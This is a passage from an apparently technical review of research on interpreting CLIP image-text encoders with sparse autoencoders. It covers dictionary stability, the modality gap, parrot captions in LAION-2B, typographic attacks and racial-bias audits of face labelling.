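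Fine-tuning raises the same problem. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues use a dictionary to preserve CLIP's existing knowledge while training it on a new task (*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, 2026). Ordinary fine-tuning improves accuracy on the new task but often makes the model worse on unfamiliar kinds of images. In their experiments, it also changed the final embedding so much that only 19% of the original features were still in use.

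Their method adds two penalties to the training loss. Let $\Delta r$ be the change in an image's embedding, $\Delta s$ the change in its feature activations, $W_d$ the dictionary's directions, and $m_k$ equal to 1 if feature $k$ was active on the image before fine-tuning and 0 if it wasn't. With $p$ features in total, the penalties are

$$\lambda_{\text{resid}}\lVert \Delta r - W_d\,\Delta s\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda_{\text{add}}\,\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k}(1-m_k)\,|s_k^{\text{ft}}|$$

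where $s_k^{\text{ft}}$ is the activation of feature $k$ after fine-tuning. The first penalty discourages changes that the dictionary can't express, and the second discourages features that were not active on the image before. Morelli and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fire truck that CLIP mistakes for a pickup truck. Fine-tuning should strengthen "ladder" and weaken "red paint", which both vehicles share, without bringing in anything new. They report that the method matches or exceeds the best existing ones on ImageNet and its harder variants.

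The loss doesn't use feature labels such as "ladder" and "red paint". Shuffling all the labels in the dictionary would produce exactly the same fine-tuned model, so the model's accuracy can't confirm that the labels are correct. Its accuracy isn't strong evidence for the learned directions either. Morelli and colleagues note that a plain penalty on $\lVert\Delta r\rVert^2$, which needs no dictionary, recovers most of the robustness. Testing a dictionary of random directions would show how much of the remaining gain depends on the learned ones.

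A practical gain would support a feature's label if the feature was chosen by its label alone. One test could be to select the features labelled as places without looking at their activations on Waterbirds, remove them, and compare the result with removing equally active features that have other labels.

### Which tests have reached encoders trained on LAION-2B?

None of the studies above that specify their CLIP encoder's training data used LAION-2B. The dictionaries described in the previous section do come with some tests, but these cover the four claims unevenly:

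| Claim | LAION-2B encoders | Other encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Top images look alike | Clarity Scores in five encoders, from B/16 to bigG/14 | User-study benchmark on OpenAI's CLIP |
| Label predicts new activations | CLIP-Scope's sorting test in L/14, which uses example images instead of labels | Bouanani and colleagues: ViT-B/32, training data not stated |
| Feature responds to the named part | Text Attribution Score, for written text only | Ro and colleagues: OpenAI's B/16 and L/14 |
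| Changing the feature has the predicted effect | Daujotas's ratings of generated icons for bigG/14 | Stevens and colleagues: OpenAI's B/16; Joseph and colleagues: ViT-B/32, training data not stated |

The CLIP-Scope dictionaries are the best place to fill the gaps. They include patch tokens, so the shifted-crop test and covering parts of the image would both work almost unchanged. Steering would also be informative, since the encoder has more layers after each dictionary. The contrasting-image method could supply the labels these dictionaries lack, and a separate set of images could test those labels.

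Daujotas's dictionaries for bigG/14 have no heat maps, so testing which part of a picture a feature responds to would mean editing the picture and encoding it again. The features in the ImageNet dictionary already have labels, so one could test whether those labels predict activations, with no further training needed.

Someone should first establish how sparse that dictionary is. In the Prisma paper, Joseph and colleagues report that 122,631 of its features are active on an average image. Daujotas counted only about 58,000 live features in all, so the two counts can't both describe the dictionary under the same conditions. Differences in how they scaled the embeddings might explain the conflict. If the higher number were right, the dictionary would use almost 100 active features for each of the embedding's 1,280 numbers, and the label on any one feature would explain very little.

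Whichever dictionary they use, researchers should sample at random from the features that activate often enough to test. With 200 features, a pass rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. That would be precise enough to tell whether most labels pass a given test, which hand-picked examples cannot show.

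## Would another dictionary find the same concepts, and do images and text share them?

A label can pass every test in the previous section and still describe a feature that exists in only one dictionary. Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers set by a seed, so two runs with different seeds can learn different directions from the same activations. If a "snow" feature appears in every run, that is some evidence that the encoder itself represents snow along that direction, whereas a feature that appears only once may be an accident of that training run.

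Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, checked this by retraining dictionaries. They used CLIP, two similar encoders called SigLIP and SigLIP2, and AIMv2, an autoregressive model. Running the COCO photos and captions through each model gave 600,000 embeddings.

They first compared five ways of building a dictionary. Four were sparse autoencoders: plain ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The fifth was semi-NMF, an older matrix factorisation method. All four autoencoders reconstructed the embeddings better than semi-NMF at equal sparsity, and BatchTopK did slightly better than the others, so they used it from then on. The comparison measured only reconstruction and sparsity, so it doesn't show whether the five methods find the same directions.

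### Matching two dictionaries

Two runs list their features in different orders, so comparing them requires pairing the features first. Let $w_i$ and $w'_i$ be the directions in two dictionaries of $c$ features each. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity, and the stability is the average over its pairs:

$$\text{stability} = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} w_i\cdot w'_{\pi(i)}$$

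Suppose one run finds features for "red", "two women" and "yaks", and another finds "two women", "red" and "Valentine's hearts". If the "red" and "two women" features are identical in both runs, and the "yaks" feature is at right angles to the "Valentine's hearts" feature, the stability is 2/3.

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five 4,096-feature dictionaries on the same SigLIP2 embeddings, each with a different seed. The average stability was only 0.16. They then ranked the features by energy, a feature's average activation over the whole dataset, including zeros. The top 512 features accounted for about 99% of all activation, and stability rose to 0.92 when only these were compared.

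The two figures imply that the other 3,584 features have an average similarity of at most about (0.16 × 4,096 − 0.92 × 512) / 3,584 = 0.05. Two sets of random unit vectors in a thousand dimensions would reach about 0.1, because the algorithm picks the best available partners. These rare features agree no better than chance, though some of their directions may be shorter than length 1, which would also lower the score.

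Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that the high-energy features are a reliable basis for studying a model, while the rest should be treated with caution. They point out that rare features can be coherent, such as those for yaks and Valentine's hearts. But these features contribute so little to reconstruction that the training objective does little to make each run learn the same ones.

This is a problem for anyone searching an encoder for something unusual. A feature that activates at strength 5 on one image in 10,000 has an energy of 0.0005. One that activates at 0.5 on every second image has an energy of 0.25, or 500 times as much, even if it only represents soft lighting. Energy also depends on the dataset, so a yak feature would rank much higher on photos from Tibet than it does on COCO.

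One-to-one matching may also exaggerate the disagreement. If one run has a single "dog" feature and another has "golden retriever" and "Labrador", only one of the two breed features can pair with "dog", although both dictionaries cover dogs.

### Changing the training data

Papadimitriou and colleagues also trained dictionaries on seven mixtures of images and captions, from five images per caption to five captions per image. Mixtures with more captions produced more features that respond to captions. They compared the dictionaries using UMAP, which plots high-dimensional vectors on a flat map and keeps similar ones close together where possible. On these maps, the features with the most energy stayed in roughly the same places for SigLIP2, SigLIP and CLIP.

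They take this as evidence that the high-energy features do not simply reflect the data, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. They judged the similarity from the maps and did not report stability scores. All seven mixtures came from COCO, so the subject matter hardly changed. A dictionary trained on everyday photographs could differ greatly from one trained on the product pictures that make up much of LAION-2B.

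### Why dictionaries split and merge concepts

A larger dictionary often has several features where a smaller one has a single feature, a pattern called feature splitting. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) derives a result that helps explain when this happens, assuming that very few concepts are active at once. If a dictionary has fewer features than there are concept directions, some directions have to share a feature, and training groups them to lose as little as possible. When the concepts are equally strong, directions at small angles to each other tend to merge.

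If a dictionary merges two directions with cosine similarity $\rho$, the best shared direction lies halfway between them and misses a fraction $(1-\rho)/2$ of each one's squared strength. For two dog breeds with $\rho = 0.8$, the loss is 10%.

Now suppose the dictionary has room for one more feature. The two breeds together appear in 5% of images, while yaks appear in 0.01% and have no feature yet. Splitting the dog feature reduces the average error by 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. A yak feature would recover everything about yaks but reduce the average error by only 0.0001. Splitting the dog feature therefore reduces the error 50 times as much, so a dictionary can have dozens of dog features before it has one for yaks. The same calculation may also explain why rare features vary between runs. Features for many rare concepts would each reduce the error by about the same tiny amount, so chance may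 decide which of them the dictionary learns.

Sparsity also affects how a dictionary divides concepts into features. In the earlier example, a dictionary limited to one feature per image needs a "red ball" feature, while one allowed two can combine "red" with "round". Daujotas found a different kind of merging in his dictionaries for LAION-2B images, where stricter sparsity replaced specific features with more general ones. The number of dog features in a dictionary therefore doesn't reliably show how many kinds of dog the encoder represents.

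### The Matryoshka autoencoder

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid choosing one level of sparsity by training on many at once. Their Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, has the usual encoder and decoder. For each image, it keeps only the strongest feature and reconstructs the embedding, then does the same with the strongest 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the size of the dictionary. The loss adds up all the errors:

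$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h}\alpha_i\,\lVert x-\hat{x}_i\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the reconstruction at level $i$ and $h$ is the number of levels. The uniform version sets every weight $\alpha_i$ to 1. The reverse-weighted version uses $\alpha_i = h - i + 1$, so reconstructions from the fewest features get the largest weights. The codes are nested because the two strongest features are always among the four strongest. After training, the user can keep as many features as the task needs.

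They trained on the image embeddings of CC3M, a set of about three million image-caption pairs, using CLIP encoders of sizes L/14 and B/16. These are their results on ImageNet for dictionaries of 6,144 features, with the number of active features worked out from the share of zeros that they report:

| Dictionary | Share of activations that are zero | Active features per image | Variance unexplained |
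|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty, $\lambda = 0.003$ | 64.9% | about 2,160 | 0.4% |
| TopK, trained with $k = 64$ | 95.0% | about 310 | 17.2% |
| TopK, trained with $k = 256$ | 90.0% | about 610 | 1.1% |
| Matryoshka, reverse-weighted | 82.9% | about 1,050 | 0.7% |
| Matryoshka, uniform | 74.8% | about 1,550 | 0.2% |

The paper presents this as the best trade-off so far between sparsity and accuracy. But both Matryoshka dictionaries use more active features than the 768 numbers in the L/14 embedding, so even a code with "80% sparsity" is longer than the vector it describes. The TopK rows are also odd. With 64 active features out of 6,144, 99% of the values would be zero, so the evaluation must have lifted the limit that applied during training.

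In a second, more useful experiment, Zaigrajew and colleagues kept only the strongest features of each image and gradually increased their number. With very few features, the Matryoshka dictionary did slightly worse than a TopK dictionary trained with $k = 32$. The TopK dictionaries stopped improving soon after the number of features passed the $k$ used in training, while the Matryoshka dictionary kept improving. It also had fewer dead features, with 4 in the reverse-weighted version compared with about 300 in each TopK dictionary.

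So a single dictionary can be used at many levels of detail. The nesting orders features only by strength, so the dictionary's concepts don't necessarily form a hierarchy from broad to narrow. For example, the strongest feature in a close-up of the Irish flag could be very specific.

Following *Discover-then-Name*, Zaigrajew and colleagues name each feature with the vocabulary word whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the feature's direction. After validation, 140 features in the reverse-weighted dictionary, or about 2%, had a valid name. One is "smile", with a similarity of 0.59, and both the images and the captions that activate it most strongly are about smiling. Others include "trio", for groups of three, and "germany". When they strengthened "germany" in the embedding of a photo of an Irish police car, that photo remained the closest match, but a German police car became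 the second closest.

The names also provide some evidence about merging. Among features with activations above 15, a smaller share had valid names in the TopK dictionaries than in the Matryoshka ones. Zaigrajew and colleagues think this supports the idea that strict limits create composite features, which no single word describes. The same explanation could apply to many of the other 98%, and they acknowledge that not every feature matches a simple concept in their vocabulary.

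### The modality gap and misleading names

A feature may also lack a good name because CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of their shared space, a separation called the modality gap. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that two images or two captions were on average more similar to each other than an image was to a caption. The gap can persist during training because the loss only compares an image's similarity to one caption with its similarity to the other captions in the batch (and likewise for each caption and the images). If an offset lowers an image's similarity to every caption by the same amount, the probabilities used in the loss stay the same.

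The gap can change which word lies closest to a feature. Suppose a vector has three numbers: one for snow, one for photography, and one that is positive for images and negative for text. A snow feature learned from images may contain part of the third number, as in $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$. It then compares with two phrases as follows:

| Phrase | Vector | Dot product with the feature | Dot product without the third number |
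|---|---|---|---|
| "snow" | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | −0.28 | 0.36 |
| "a photo" | (0, 0.96, −0.28) | −0.22 | 0 |

The feature has nothing to do with photography, but its nearest phrase is "a photo" because that phrase lies closer to the region containing the images. If every phrase had the same third number, the gap would lower all the scores equally and "snow" would rank first.

A common remedy is to subtract the average image vector from each image vector and the average text vector from each text vector. This removes the offset shared by all vectors of one kind, but it can't correct a mismatch that affects only some concepts, such as snow but not dogs.

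*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) introduced SpLiCE, which describes an image as a sparse sum of text vectors from a fixed dictionary of words found in captions. Each feature therefore has a name from the outset, and the dictionary is the same every time. SpLiCE would score a perfect 1 on the stability measure above because someone chose its dictionary in advance, so high stability alone doesn't show that a dictionary's directions belong to the encoder.

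The method has to build image vectors out of text vectors, so the gap between the two is still a problem. Its fixed vocabulary also can't include a concept that has no word. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) raises this second objection to an earlier system that trained CLIP to use a predefined vocabulary, and argues that such a vocabulary prevents the model from representing higher-level ideas that the words don't cover.

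### Features for images and features for captions

In a dictionary learned from images and captions together, a "banana" feature could respond to both or to only one. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this by dividing each feature's average activation on images by the sum of its averages on images and on captions. A score of 1 means the feature responds only to images, 0 only to captions, and 0.5 to both equally. In all four models, most scores were close to 0 or 1. Weighted by energy, almost all the activation came from features that respond to one kind of input.

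To test whether these features simply encode the input's type, image or text, the paper projected all the embeddings onto each feature's direction and measured how well the result separates images from captions. Many directions did little better than chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, so they are nearly orthogonal to the difference between images and captions. Features that separated the two almost perfectly tended to have very high energy. A shared dictionary has only one bias vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ for both kinds of input, so it probably has to use some features to represent the offset between them, and those would be active on a large share of all images or all captions.

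A direction that barely separates images from captions can still belong to a feature that responds to only one of them. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity step, which keeps only the strongest features. Suppose banana photos score around 0.30 along a direction and banana captions around 0.34, while everything else scores near zero. The direction is useless for telling images from text in general. But if a feature must score 0.32 to be among the strongest, it will activate for the captions but not the photos, so a different feature has to represent the photos.

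To find such pairs, they defined a bridge score for an image feature $i$ and a caption feature $j$:

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[f_i(\text{image})\,f_j(\text{caption})\big]\;(w_i\cdot w_j)$$

The score is averaged over matching pairs of images and captions, and it is high if an image feature and a caption feature tend to be active together and point in similar directions. In CLIP, the caption feature for "banana" connects to several image features, such as bananas on a table and bananas in someone's hand. The links are often many-to-many. However, the score favours features that are active on many inputs, because it doesn't correct for how often they would coincide by chance.

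### One concept, two directions

Lee and colleagues think a deeper cause of the split is that the same concept can have different directions in images and text. For CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, they trained one dictionary on COCO images and another on the captions, each with 8,192 features. Across matching image-caption pairs, they computed the correlation between every image feature and every caption feature, which corrects for features that are active often. They then measured the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the two features' directions.

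More correlated features pointed in more similar directions, but even above a correlation of 0.8 the distances did not cluster near zero. In CLIP, a pair of features for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42, an angle of about 55°. A pair for policemen had a distance of 0.50, or 60°. The larger L/14 versions of the models showed the same pattern.

Part of the distance could come from the dictionaries themselves, since two dictionaries for the same images would not match perfectly either. For common concepts, the choice of seed is unlikely to explain a distance of 0.42. Papadimitriou and colleagues' most-used features had an average similarity of 0.92 between seeds, or a distance of 0.08, although that was in SigLIP2 and is only a rough guide. For rare concepts, seed effects could easily be as large as 0.42. It would help to train a second image dictionary for each model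 and measure its distance from the first. The paired features may also differ in meaning. For example, an image feature could respond to baseball fields while its partner responds to any mention of the sport.

Lee and colleagues also prove that a modality gap implies at least one concept with two directions, assuming that an image and its caption contain exactly the same concepts at the same strengths. Real captions leave things out. If a picture shows a dog on grass and its caption mentions only the dog, the pair has a cosine similarity of 0.71 when "dog" and "grass" are perpendicular and equally strong in the image, even if "dog" has exactly the same direction in both. The measured distances are therefore better evidence than the proof.

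If a concept has two directions, a shared dictionary with enough room will give it two features, since that reconstructs both directions without error. Other researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the loss. The group-sparse penalty of Kaushik and colleagues adds $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ to the loss for each feature, where $a$ and $b$ are its activations on the image and the caption. If the activations are 1, the penalty is 2 for two separate features and 1.41 for a shared one. The Iso-Energy penalty of Dhimoïla and colleagues is lower for features that are active on both images and captions.

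Lee and colleagues calculated how these penalties affect a single concept whose two directions have a cosine similarity of $\rho$. The Iso-Energy penalty changes nothing until its weight reaches $2(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$. Above that weight, training replaces both directions with one halfway between them, and the dictionary loses a fraction $(1-\rho)/2$ of the squared strength. For the baseball pair, with $\rho = 0.58$, the threshold is 0.53 and the dictionary loses 21%. The group-sparse penalty has a similar threshold, and if its weight is much too large, both features stop activating.

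Their alternative is to train one dictionary for images and one for text, and then pair the features by correlation using the Hungarian algorithm. This changes no directions. To test it, they trained on CC3M and compared images with texts using only the feature activations. The first three results columns show how often the right COCO caption ranked first for an image, and the last three show zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet:

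| Encoder | Captions: shared | Captions: shared, group-sparse | Captions: two, paired | ImageNet: shared | ImageNet: shared, group-sparse | ImageNet: two, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32 | 6.1% | 7.1% | 16.0% | 15.7% | 26.6% | 25.1% |
| CLIP L/14 | 18.2% | 14.2% | 22.6% | 38.9% | 45.0% | 35.9% |
| OpenCLIP B/32 | 8.9% | 10.1% | 21.0% | 18.7% | 34.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenCLIP L/14 | 26.5% | 23.7% | 27.4% | 50.9% | 53.9% | 42.4% |

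Lee and colleagues emphasise that paired dictionaries give the best retrieval in every encoder. The advantage over a plain shared dictionary is 12 points in OpenCLIP B/32 but 0.9 in OpenCLIP L/14, which is less than the 2.2 points by which the paired dictionaries' results varied between runs. The paired dictionaries have a clearer lead in OpenCLIP L/14 when the right caption only has to rank in the top ten (62.0% against 54.5%). On ImageNet, the plain shared dictionary does better than the paired ones in both L/14 encoders, by 8.5 points in OpenCLIP L/14.

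The results on ImageNet may be weak because pairing by correlation needs many examples of each concept, and ImageNet has many narrow classes that rarely appear in ordinary captions. Forcing each image feature to have exactly one partner could also hurt, since the bridge scores suggest that the links are often many-to-many.

### Sparsity during training

Qin and colleagues avoid the problem by training a new CLIP model that is sparse from the start. They add a ReLU after the last projection, which makes every number in the embedding zero or positive, and they make the embedding 72 times wider than usual, with 55,296 numbers instead of 768. Each number is a feature, so there is no separate dictionary.

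When no number in the embeddings is negative, an image and a caption have a dot product of zero unless they share an active feature. The ordinary CLIP loss then favours sparse features that respond to both images and text, because a matching pair has to share features and a mismatched pair should share as few as possible. The ReLU also removes the freedom to rotate all the vectors together. That freedom was one reason not to expect single numbers in an ordinary embedding to match concepts. In small trials on 15 million pairs, widening the embedding improved accuracy only with the ReLU.

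Qin and colleagues then trained two sparse L/14 models on the 2.2 billion pairs of MetaCLIP, a different dataset from LAION-2B. Capping the logit scale (the inverse of the temperature $\tau$) at 50 left 0.66% of the features active, and capping it at 40 left 0.47%, or about 260 per input. They say they cannot fully explain this effect. The model capped at 50 scored 77.1% on ImageNet, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary model trained the same way, but averaged half a point higher across six classification tests. In retrieval on COCO, it ranked the right caption first for 59.9% of images, compared with 62.7% for the ordinary model. They suspect that it focuses on the main subject of a picture, while COCO captions often mention several subjects.

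Most features of the sparser model respond to both images and text, unlike those in the dictionaries of Papadimitriou and colleagues, and this makes them easy to name. Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 English words through the text encoder and found which ones activate each feature most strongly. For one feature, the words are mostly British cities, and the images show British money, buildings and food. Qin and colleagues report that words and images agree for most features, but they give examples rather than a percentage.

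These results show that a model can represent images and text with the same features and lose little accuracy. They are weaker evidence about existing encoders, and Qin and colleagues caution that what they learn from sparse models does not transfer directly to ordinary ones. The wider projection also makes the image encoder 14% larger, and they don't know how much of the good performance comes from the increase in size.

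Sparse CLIP raises a similar question about seeds, since a second model might learn different features. Qin and colleagues looked at how features change during a single run. One feature first responded to goatees, then to Ryan Gosling and finally to David Beckham. If a feature can change that much, the concepts in the finished model may depend on chance during training. Comparing two complete runs would show whether they do.

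### Is one shared dictionary the right model?

The strongest argument for a shared dictionary is that CLIP-style training aligns images with text, so their common content should have common directions. Many directions in Papadimitriou and colleagues' dictionaries are nearly neutral between the two, and they attribute the split between images and text largely to the sparsity step. A shared dictionary also makes pictures and sentences easy to compare, because each feature number refers to the same concept in both. Its good ImageNet results in the L/14 encoders suggest that sharing has some practical value.

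Lee and colleagues reply that when two directions differ, a shared feature has to distort at least one of them. In their tests on COCO with OpenCLIP L/14, a plain shared dictionary had a reconstruction error of 0.133. Adding the group-sparse penalty raised the error to 0.162, while using separate dictionaries lowered it to 0.129. So for an ordinary encoder, separate dictionaries describe the vectors more faithfully, though here the gain over a plain shared dictionary is small. Anyone who wants to know what an image encoder represents has little reason to let captions influence the directions. Text can be used afterwards to suggest names, and a name based on correlation over many image-caption pairs depends less on the modality gap than the nearest word does.

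Zaigrajew and colleagues trained one uniform Matryoshka dictionary only on captions and another only on images. The caption dictionary left 1.5% of the variance in ImageNet images unexplained, and the image dictionary left 2.6% of the variance in captions unexplained. These results could reflect shared directions, but the dictionaries again used well over 1,000 active features to rebuild 768 numbers. With that many directions available, good reconstruction doesn't require the concepts to be the same.

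Hardly any of this evidence comes from an encoder known to have been trained on LAION-2B. Papadimitriou and colleagues don't specify which CLIP model they used. Lee and colleagues don't name the training data of their OpenCLIP encoders, but they cite Cherti and colleagues, who trained models on LAION data, so LAION-2B is a reasonable guess.

The clear exception is Daujotas's ImageNet dictionary for bigG/14, which Qin and colleagues used for comparison. On a sample of web images, its average Clarity Score (how alike the images for each feature are) was 0.450, barely above the dataset's baseline of 0.422, while the sparser Sparse CLIP model scored 0.557. But Qin and colleagues counted any activation above 0.001 and found more than 10,000 active features per image in Daujotas's dictionary. The score may therefore mostly reflect very weak activations, and it is little evidence of how alike the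 top images for each feature are.

Daujotas's two dictionaries, which both appear to describe bigG/14, would also allow a first stability test on a LAION-2B encoder without new training. The test would match each feature in one dictionary to the most similar direction in the other. Each dictionary has about 60,000 live features. Among that many random directions in 1,280 dimensions, the best match would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.12, so real matches should be easy to recognise. The features that appear in both would be the best candidates for concepts that belong to the encoder, because the dictionaries differ in seed, size and training images.

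## Can the contents of LAION-2B be traced in what the encoders represent?

Suppose every dictionary trained on an encoder contains a feature for wedding cakes. LAION-2B contains many pictures of wedding cakes, but that alone doesn't show that they caused the feature. If they did, the encoder would have had no such feature, or a weaker one, with different training data.

The best way to test whether a wedding-cake feature depends on the wedding cakes in the training data is to replace those image-text pairs with the same number of others, train a second encoder with the same settings, and look for the feature again. Each version of the data needs several dictionaries, since rare features appear with some seeds and not others, and ideally several encoders. The encoders don't share a representation space, so researchers have to match features by their activations on the same images rather than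 by their directions.

Comparing existing encoders takes less compute than training new ones, but existing encoders rarely differ only in their data. A third approach is to count how often many concepts occur in the dataset and check whether the common ones are better represented. This can cover thousands of concepts, but common concepts may also be easier to recognise or have clearer captions. Dictionaries add a complication because a concept's frequency affects both what the encoder learns from its training images and what the dictionary learns from its own. If a dictionary trained on LAION-2B images has more features for common concepts, the dictionary's bias towards common concepts could explain the result, regardless of what the encoder learned.

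Searching LAION-2B for images that activate a feature does not show that the encoder learned the feature from them. OpenAI trained its encoder on other data, but a wedding cake feature in that encoder would also activate on the wedding cakes in LAION-2B. The dataset has 2.32 billion images, so a feature that activates on only one image in ten million would still activate on about 230 of them. Even a random direction has twenty images that activate it most. The search also leaves out the captions, which the training loss depends on.

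### Written text in images

Many LAION-2B captions repeat words that are visible in the image. Lin, He and colleagues (2023) call these parrot captions in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*. They ran a text-reading model over 1.99 billion of the images and compared the words it found in each image with the image's caption. For example, if a poster reads "Summer Jazz Festival" and its caption is "Summer Jazz Festival poster", the image contains three of the caption's four words, or 75%.

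The model found text in 54.6% of the images, and 33.4% of all images shared at least one word with their captions. On average, 15% of a caption's words appeared in its image, or 30% when near matches counted. Near matches allow for misread letters but can also pair different words. According to the paper's introduction, over 90% of captions share a word with the image, but by the paper's own counts the share is only 61% even among images with text.

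LAION's filter probably raised these numbers. Lin and colleagues erased the text from images, filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels, and again measured the similarity to the caption with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, the model LAION had used for filtering. The average similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing the areas where other images had text lowered it only to 0.326. The words therefore add about 0.03, enough to lift a pair from 0.26 to above LAION's cut-off of 0.28. But 0.297 is also above the cut-off, so many of these pairs would have passed without text. In CC12M, a set of about 12 million pairs selected by rules instead of CLIP, 37% of images contain text and 6% of caption words appear in the image. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so the filter may explain only part of the gap.

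To find out what parrot captions do to a model, Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models on subsets of LAION-2B, with the same settings for every subset of a given size. These are the zero-shot results for their ViT-B encoders:

| Training subset | Pairs | ImageNet | Average retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12 million | 31.4% | 29.9% |
| Images without text | 12 million | 37.0% | 31.8% |
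| Images with text | 12 million | 12.9% | 17.2% |
| Random | 3 million | 13.1% | 14.8% |
| Images with text, no caption word repeated | 3 million | 13.2% | 16.4% |
| Images with text, at least 30% of caption words repeated | 3 million | 2.9% | 8.4% |
| Images with text, all caption words repeated | 3 million | 1.3% | 7.6% |

The 3-million-pair subsets separate the effect of text in images from the effect of captions that repeat it. When every image contained text but no caption repeated it, the model did about as well as one trained on random pairs. When captions repeated the text, the model learned little else. A model can match such pairs by reading the text, without recognising what the picture shows. The subsets also differ in other ways, such as caption length, so repetition may not explain the whole drop in performance.

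The same experiments suggest that a stricter similarity cut-off could have raised the share of LAION-2B pairs that teach a model to read text and little else. Pairs whose similarity fell by at least 0.2 when Lin and colleagues erased the text had a higher average similarity (0.360) than pairs whose similarity rose (0.319). Yet a ViT-B trained on the first group reached only 1.2% on ImageNet, compared with 12.3% for one trained on the second.

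The models trained on images with text were also the best at matching a picture of a word on a blank background to the word itself. Lin and colleagues then trained a model on 107 million LAION-2B pairs with no detected text in the image. Its average similarity on the word pictures was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and 0.368 for OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B. The smaller dataset is unlikely to explain the low score, because a model trained on 128 million unfiltered web pairs scored 0.268, although it was much worse at recognising objects (17.6% on ImageNet, against 52.6% for the filtered model).

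Lin and colleagues conclude from the other two scores that OpenCLIP's encoder is more biased towards text than OpenAI's. This conclusion is less certain because similarities from different models aren't on a common scale. An encoder that gives all matching pairs higher similarities would also get higher scores. Comparing how far each encoder scores the right word above wrong ones would be fairer.

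### From parrot captions to typographic attacks

A typographic attack like the "iPod" label on the apple works only if the encoder can read the word and gives it more weight than the apple. Training on parrot captions encourages both. If a book cover shows a lighthouse and its caption is the title, the model can match the cover to its caption by reading the title and ignoring the lighthouse.

The text-erasing experiment suggests how strong this effect is. At a temperature of 0.01, an extra 0.029 of similarity multiplies a label's odds by about 17. If sticking the word "iPod" on the apple raises the image's similarity to that word by this much, the model will choose "iPod" unless "apple" was previously more than 17 times as likely.

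The retraining experiments don't include such attacks; they tested whether a model can read a word on a blank background, where there is no object to override. The text-free model would probably resist attacks better, and since Lin and colleagues released it, anyone can test it on RTA-100, the set of real-world attacks used earlier. A fair comparison would need a second model trained on 107 million pairs selected in the same way, but with text left in.

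### Faces and the word "criminal"

In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (2023), Birhane and colleagues compared three ViT-L/14 models: OpenAI's, one trained on LAION-400M and one trained on LAION-2B. They used 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, in which people wear the same grey T-shirt and have neutral expressions, under controlled lighting. The people photographed had stated their own race and gender.

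The model had to assign each portrait one of eight labels: "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person". Seven come from a test in the original CLIP paper, and Birhane and colleagues added "human being".

| Training data | All portraits labelled "human being" | Black men labelled "criminal" | Black women labelled "criminal" |
|---|---|---|---|
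| OpenAI's private pairs | 13.4% | 20.4% | 22.1% |
| LAION-400M | 18.6% | 14.0% | 21.2% |
| LAION-2B | 9.4% | 77.4% | 41.3% |

The percentages are consistent with a sample of 93 Black men and 104 Black women, so the number of Black men labelled "criminal" rose from 13 to 72. The choice of portraits can't explain a difference that large. Whatever the cause, sorting portraits with the LAION-2B model and these labels would give racist results.

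Birhane and colleagues attribute the change to the larger dataset, but the LAION-2B model also processed more than twice as many samples during training as the LAION-400M model, and the batch sizes differ, as they acknowledge. Repeating the test on the model from Cherti and colleagues' shorter LAION-2B run would remove the difference in training length.

The labels are another problem. People rarely write "human being" in a caption for a portrait, so a low score for that phrase may reflect how captions are written more than whether the model recognises a person. The options also included no ordinary description, such as "a man in a grey T-shirt". *DataComp* (2023) repeated the CLIP paper's test with race and gender labels among the options, and its models gave faces a non-human label at most 0.1% of the time. Those models were also trained on different data, so the labels may not be the only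 reason for the low rate.

Because the audit chose the highest-scoring label, a small change in similarity can also greatly change the results. The audit multiplied similarities by 100 before turning them into probabilities, so a rise of 0.02 for "criminal" multiplies its odds by about 7. Because the portraits are very alike, many could switch labels together. Birhane and colleagues warn that other labels, other wording or a smaller architecture could reverse the result. They argue the finding still matters because they followed the standard code and settings and used unusually well-controlled photos.

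In their follow-up, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) ran the test on 14 OpenCLIP models and confirmed part of this warning. With the larger dataset, the probability of labelling a Black man "criminal" rose by 65% in the ViT-L models but fell by 20% in the smaller ViT-B ones. For Latino men, it rose by 69% in the ViT-L models and fell by 47% in the ViT-B ones. The models gave faces fewer ape labels as the dataset grew. The 65% probably means percentage points, since the first audit found an increase from 14.0% to 77.4%, or 63 points, on the same images and labels.

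Birhane and colleagues conclude that the effect of more data depends on the size of the model. This may be true, since a larger encoder may learn associations that a smaller one misses. But the ViT-L result comes from just two training runs, one on LAION-2B and one on LAION-400M that supplied two successive checkpoints of L/14. We can't tell from these runs how much the use of "criminal" would vary if the same model were trained twice.

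### Is there a link to the captions?

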